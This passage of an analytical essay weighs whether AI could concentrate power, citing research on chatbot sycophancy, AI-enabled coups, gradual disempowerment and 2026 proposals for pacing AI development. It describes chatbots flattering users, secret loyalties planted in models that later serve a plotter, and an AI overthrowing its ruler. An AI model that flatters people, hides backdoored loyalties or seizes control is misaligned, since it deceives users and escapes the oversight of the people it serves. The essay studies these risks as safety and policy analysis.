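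*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found more resistance than this suggests. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or invest in shares. They first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

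The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the person was inclined to do. Even so, it moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the chatbot to drive such people apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than people who had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it, and learn from the facts and arguments that come with it.

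People also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weak. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be about as flattering as people like, which fits the finding that moderately warm chatbots were more popular than very warm ones. The thumbs-up figures don't contradict this, because they don't show how the same users would have rated a franker answer.

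People dislike heavy flattery, which gives competing companies a reason to limit it. A singleton would have less reason to do so because it would have no customers to lose.

### From present chatbots to a ruler

In these experiments, AI appeared to have a large effect on choices, a modest one on attachments and only a brief one on values. But the bookselling chatbots were instructed to persuade, while the chatbots in the values experiment were instructed not to take sides. Values may be harder to change than a choice of book, or the chatbots may not have tried to change them. Teng's result suggests that how hard the AI was trying explains at least some of the difference.

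Even the strongest effect falls well short of control. Instructing a chatbot to persuade people raised the share who took a sponsored book by about 34 percentage points, compared with a chatbot that only showed those books first. If persuasion worked as well on the hundred households, about 34 would lose interest in the coast and 66 would still want the forty places. That probably overstates the effect, because people care more about where they live than about a free e-book.

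However, a ruler could try again. If each attempt won over 34% of the remaining households, 66 would be left after the first attempt, 44 after the second and 29 after the third, which is fewer than the number of places. But if the households that resisted the first attempt were the stubborn ones, the number left might never fall below fifty. The experiments on books, policy and finance each stopped after one conversation, so we can't tell from them which would happen.

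A superintelligence would also have far more information and control than the models in these experiments, which communicated by text or voice and knew little about the people they were talking to. Ethics boards also kept the researchers from doing serious harm. A ruler of the world could know each family's history, choose its children's teachers and decide what its neighbours heard, so it might change what people want even if chatbots have only small effects. But methods that have large effects on a paid volunteer with nothing at stake may not work on someone determined to keep a home.

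None of the experiments tried to weaken the desire for rank, which abundance can't satisfy. Researchers could test fairly easily whether an AI can weaken it. They could measure how much extra people will pay for a print that others can't have, as in the exclusivity experiments, and measure it again after months of conversation with an AI that discourages them from comparing themselves with others.

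### What longer trials would have to show

To test directly whether an AI can control what people want, researchers would randomly assign people to an AI that tried to change a particular want, an AI that didn't, or no AI, and follow them for years. They would have to name the intended change beforehand and then find it in nearly everyone, including people who had tried to resist. A change in the average wouldn't be enough, because a few people who still want the same thing can fight over it.

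The change would also have to affect what people do when they have to give something up, such as whether they turn down a house they once wanted. It would have to last after people learned what the AI had been doing and heard from someone who disagreed with it. The researchers would need to assign whole towns as well as individuals to experimental groups, since people who live among unchanged neighbours may go back to wanting what their neighbours want.

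No ethics board should let researchers use AI to change unwilling people's desires. Researchers could work with volunteers who want to be rid of envy or a craving, but volunteers cooperate, so success with them would be little evidence that the method would work on anyone who refused.

The most informative experiment would measure what people want a year or more after the AI is gone. If their old wants had returned by then, this kind of influence would last only as long as the AI kept exerting it. That would be reassuring about a chatbot, which people can stop using, but much less so about a single superintelligence, which could keep influencing people for as long as it ruled.

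## Who would hold the power, and how people could lose agency without a single ruler

In most of the persuasion experiments, a person chose the AI's goal. The bookselling chatbots praised sponsored books because researchers told them to. A superintelligence that reshaped people's wants might also be following someone's orders, or it might have goals of its own. Even if no single AI or person took charge, people could lose control of their lives if companies and governments gradually stopped needing them.

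| | The AI rules for itself | A small group commands the AI | Nobody rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets effective demand? | The AI, through the incomes and rations it grants | The group, through what it lets others have | Markets in which AI-run firms outspend people |
| Who could shape wants? | The AI | The group, as far as the AI obeys | Many companies, states and AIs, with no common plan |
| Does competition continue? | Only where the AI allows it | Yes, inside the group and for its favour | Yes, and it drives people's loss of influence |
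| Whom can people hold to account? | Nobody | Nobody, though they may know who is responsible | Individual firms and officials, but nobody for the overall result |

It may be hard to tell whether a group really commands its AI, because anyone who gives orders to a superintelligence has to rely on it to explain what the orders will do and whether it has carried them out. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman raised a similar worry in a November 2026 memo, writing that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that the memo called for shared limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people.

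### A ruler who needs no soldiers

Dictators have always needed soldiers who will shoot, officials who will pass on orders, and workers who will keep the electricity running. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow had tanks in the streets, but the special forces they were counting on refused to storm the parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this check. If machines can fight, administer and work, a ruler no longer needs the cooperation of people who might refuse. Davidson describes three ways a small group could take power in Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025):

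- In a military coup, the plotters subvert the armed forces that a country already has.
- With self-built hard power, a private group creates AI-controlled forces of its own.
- In autocratisation, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks and balances on the office.

Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If ten copies of one program replace them, and that program has an 80% chance of obeying, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all ten obey rises to about 80%. Real commanders watch one another and often follow the majority, so the 11% figure is too low, but a plotter still faces a higher risk of refusal from ten people than from one program.

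The same uniformity could protect people. If developers reliably trained the program to refuse illegal orders, every copy would refuse. A plotter would therefore want to interfere with the training. Davidson warns of secret loyalties, which someone could insert during a model's development and which would be hard to detect later. The model might behave perfectly for years, including in the army, and then help whoever planted the loyalty.

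Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training models not to assist in coups, auditing them for secret loyalties, and giving several independent institutions access to the most capable systems. If courts, legislators and opposition parties also had strong AI, they could at least understand what a president's loyal AI was doing.

A human ruler might treat people better than an indifferent machine would, out of sympathy or a wish to be loved. But a ruler who also wanted rank might use the AI to make people desire official honours more, or admire the ruler, rather than to make them content as equals. Competition would also continue within the ruling group, whose members could still plot against one another. Unless technology prevented it, the ruler would eventually die, and they could fight over the succession.

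The AI could also overthrow the ruler. To seize power with it, the ruler has to trust it with weapons and get rid of many of the people who might have kept watch over it. If the AI turned out to have other goals, the ruler would already have completed most of the steps needed for an AI takeover.

### Owning what everyone depends on

A small group could buy similar power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores an extreme scenario in which AGI concentrates the world economy in a few companies. He thinks people worry so much about whether humans will control AI that they neglect who will control those humans.

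In Carvalho's account, governments want growth and fear falling behind other countries, so they give AI companies their own, more generous laws. The companies use this advantage to buy other firms, until much of the world's energy, transport and other industry belongs to what he calls an "AI black hole", based mainly in the United States and China. The companies then become tied to the state because they matter to national security. A company in this position could put pressure on a country by withdrawing the AI that its economy runs on, much as strikers put pressure on an employer by withdrawing their work.

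Two other changes would make matters worse. The rich would no longer depend on everyone else's work, so they would have reason to undo reforms such as public education and little reason to pay for a universal basic income. People might also become less capable. If a machine will always do a job better, people have less reason to learn it, and the young have fewer successful adults to learn from. Economists often assume that people will keep some tasks at which they have a comparative advantage, but Carvalho points out that human ability may not stay fixed while AI improves.

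Carvalho thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies, which suffered both technological disruption and alienation from their own cultures. He gives the samurai as a milder example. They had spent their lives mastering the sword, but conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat them. Their social position and traditions did not last long after that.

Fierce competition among European empires also did little to protect most of the people they colonised. Siam was an exception, keeping its independence partly by exploiting the rivalry between Britain and France. Rivalry among the powerful helps other people when they can move between the rivals or bargain with them, as in Thompson's model of neighbouring superintelligences.

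Carvalho treats competition policy as a critical tool, along with changes to political institutions. For example, regulators could stop a leading AI company from buying power stations and shipping lines. This would help against the black hole, which forms only if other companies find it hard to catch up with the leaders. But a hundred competing companies could replace workers as thoroughly as one could, and Carvalho says that the loss of mutual dependence and the fall in human ability can happen even if other companies catch up easily.

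### When institutions stop needing people

In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence as institutions come to depend on them less, without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today largely because they can't function without people. Votes and consumer boycotts also help, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more. They think people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

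**The economy.** In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. AI could break this circle. It can work without rest, developers can copy it for the cost of the computing power, and employers don't have to pay it a minimum wage. A firm that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Workers who expected AI to take a job would stop training for that job, so employers would turn to AI even sooner.

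People might still want the same things during this process, but they would lose the means to get them, like Adam Smith's poor man, who would like a coach and six horses but cannot afford them.

People could lose agency even while everyone was getting richer. Suppose people account for 90 of every 100 units spent in an economy, and their spending grows by 2% a year while total spending grows by 10%. After thirty years people spend 163, so they are about 80% richer, but total spending is 1,745 and their share has fallen from 90% to about 9%. If the price of land has risen in step with total spending, each person can afford only about a tenth as much of it as before. People might all have excellent medical care and endless entertainment but be unable to afford land on the coast, because it had been bought for data centres.

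Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI firms outbid people for so much land and energy that people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is enormously rich.

Culture has always needed people to pass it on. Some harmful ideas and customs spread, but a custom that destroyed the communities practising it usually disappeared too. If AIs can write, choose and pass on stories and ideologies, a harmful ideology could survive even if its followers did not. Culture would also change faster. People learned slowly to be wary of spam and online radicalisation, and they would have less time to learn about new dangers.

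Human culture might still flourish while people lost influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and reach a wider audience than ever, yet remain marginal in the countries around them. People could likewise have more songs and better tools for making them, but little say in the direction of the wider culture. An AI companion with unlimited patience would affect what people wanted from one another, even though nobody would have planned those wants.

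Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff the administration. That gave even autocrats a reason to educate people and tolerate some of their demands. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. A state that funded itself by taxing AI profits and defended itself with machines would have much less reason to care what its citizens thought, even if it still held elections.

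These changes would reinforce one another. Citizens might vote to protect human jobs, but companies that profited from automation could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on changing public opinion. Like the argument about coups, this one rests on people's power to withhold cooperation. A coup leader takes advantage of the loss of that power, while here people lose it through thousands of ordinary business decisions, and many of those who make the decisions may regret the result.

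The original scenario is supposed to end competition, but it would also put people under a master. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their freedom because competition continues. Any company or country that wants to keep people in charge has to worry about others that don't, just as Alexander's rats had to give up art once one sect did.

### Objections to the gradual account

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives, and parts of it may be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, noting that gradual scenarios assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That progress might not continue if millions of people were losing their jobs, because they could strike, riot or elect a government that bans the technology. They would have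 the most power to do so early on, while employers and armies still needed them. It is hard to say whether they would act in time, especially if most of them were getting richer.

Governments also stay responsive for reasons other than their dependence on citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one despite its government's large oil revenues. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. But oil can't replace workers or police, so Norway's government still depends on its people.

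Another reply is that people could own the machines. A national fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend, which would preserve their spending power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution could preserve living standards, but they doubt that people could direct an economy too fast and complex for them to follow. The fund would also have to survive politically after people had lost their bargaining power, so a country that wanted one would do best to set it up early.

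Loyal AI advisers would probably warn people what was happening. But an adviser that perfectly served the owner of a firm might also truthfully say that keeping human managers would bankrupt it. People could therefore lose agency even if everyone had a loyal AI, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that because this risk has no single culprit or decisive event, it would have to be managed largely after AI systems were in use, by controlling how society adopted them and making sure people's needs were met. Inspecting a model in a laboratory wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model might be working as intended.

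### One power or many

A single power could stop the competition that pushes people aside, but nobody could correct it if it turned bad or a small group captured it. Several powers could check one another, but each would be under pressure to hand more decisions to AI to keep up with the rest. More competition is the natural remedy for Carvalho's black hole, but it may also speed up the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

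One possible solution is to keep many powers and bind them all to a few shared limits, similar to what countries already do when they sign arms-control treaties. The limits would need reliable inspection and some penalty for cheating, and Bostrom might call a strong enough version a kind of singleton. But an inspectorate that only counted computer chips could not decide who lived on the coast or make anyone want to live elsewhere.

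AI developers have a version of this problem now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company may want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. Antitrust law is another obstacle, since it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), by September 2026 Congress had already written the antitrust bill that the companies had asked for, but the House was about to vote on a different bill, about who pays for electrical substations.

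### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a statement in which OpenAI agreed that the world might at some point need to pace AI.

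On September 29, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The commitments, which include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). A board can restrain a reckless engineer, but it offers little protection if the company's own leaders want power.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.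 The government could also block a dangerous model's release, training or internal use through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. As an experiment, Anthropic will begin with its own 14-day wait.

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely.

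Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports much of the plan but thinks it would buy too little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the delays with the group's model:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
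| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume developers apply the wait to every improved model. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, the fallback would be to resume development slowly.

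The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. He had compared Amodei's first essay on pacing, from September, to proposing that a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slow from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, written after he read the second essay, Häggström (2026) says that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50, though he thinks the driver should stop.

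David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that the plan is "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford to comply and start-ups can't. If he is right, a law meant to control powerful companies could help concentrate power in them. The objection is strongest against rules that cover small custom models, and much weaker against a law limited to the few companies at the frontier.

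In September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei partly answers this in his later plan by asking for binding law. Such a law would also let a government decide who may train the strongest models, and an elected leader seeking autocratic power might use it to favour loyal companies. The risk would depend largely on whether courts and legislators could overrule such decisions.

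### Outsiders inside the laboratories

An evaluator who sees only a finished model can test how it behaves but can't check how the company trained it or uses it. Amodei therefore wants the law to require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law, and Amodei writes that it has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House accord called for similar steps across the industry, but it is voluntary, so a company could still refuse to admit evaluators.

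Such evaluators might notice an unexplained change to a model's training, or learn that one executive had private use of a version without safeguards. These are among the most likely signs that someone is preparing a coup. The evaluators might still miss a well-hidden loyalty in the model. If they found one, they could only report it, and somebody else would have to act.

| Proposal | What it could help prevent | What it would leave open |
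|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing, as in the July letter | A race that continues only because nobody can verify a slowdown | Whether governments ever agree to use them |
| A 60–90 day waiting period | A developer pulling far ahead with a model that nobody has examined | Other uses of the model, including persuasion and war |
| Government power to block models | Training or release of a system that might escape control | Abuse of power by the government itself |
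| Embedded evaluators | Secret loyalties and private access in companies that admit them | What armies do with AI, and developers in other countries |
| Shared limits on how far AI may surpass people | A ruler too far beyond people for them to oversee | Coups that use weaker but obedient AI |
| Competition policy | One company's hold on the economy | Replacement of people by many companies at once |

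These would do little more than delay gradual disempowerment, because a company that replaces its staff with a safe, well-tested model breaks no rule. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but they say that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. Extra time could still be valuable if people used it to secure part-ownership of AI or legal rights that would be hard to repeal.

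VandeHei and Allen note that by December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had no new law on any of this. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said in September that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the next Congress to be more willing to regulate, but the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill.
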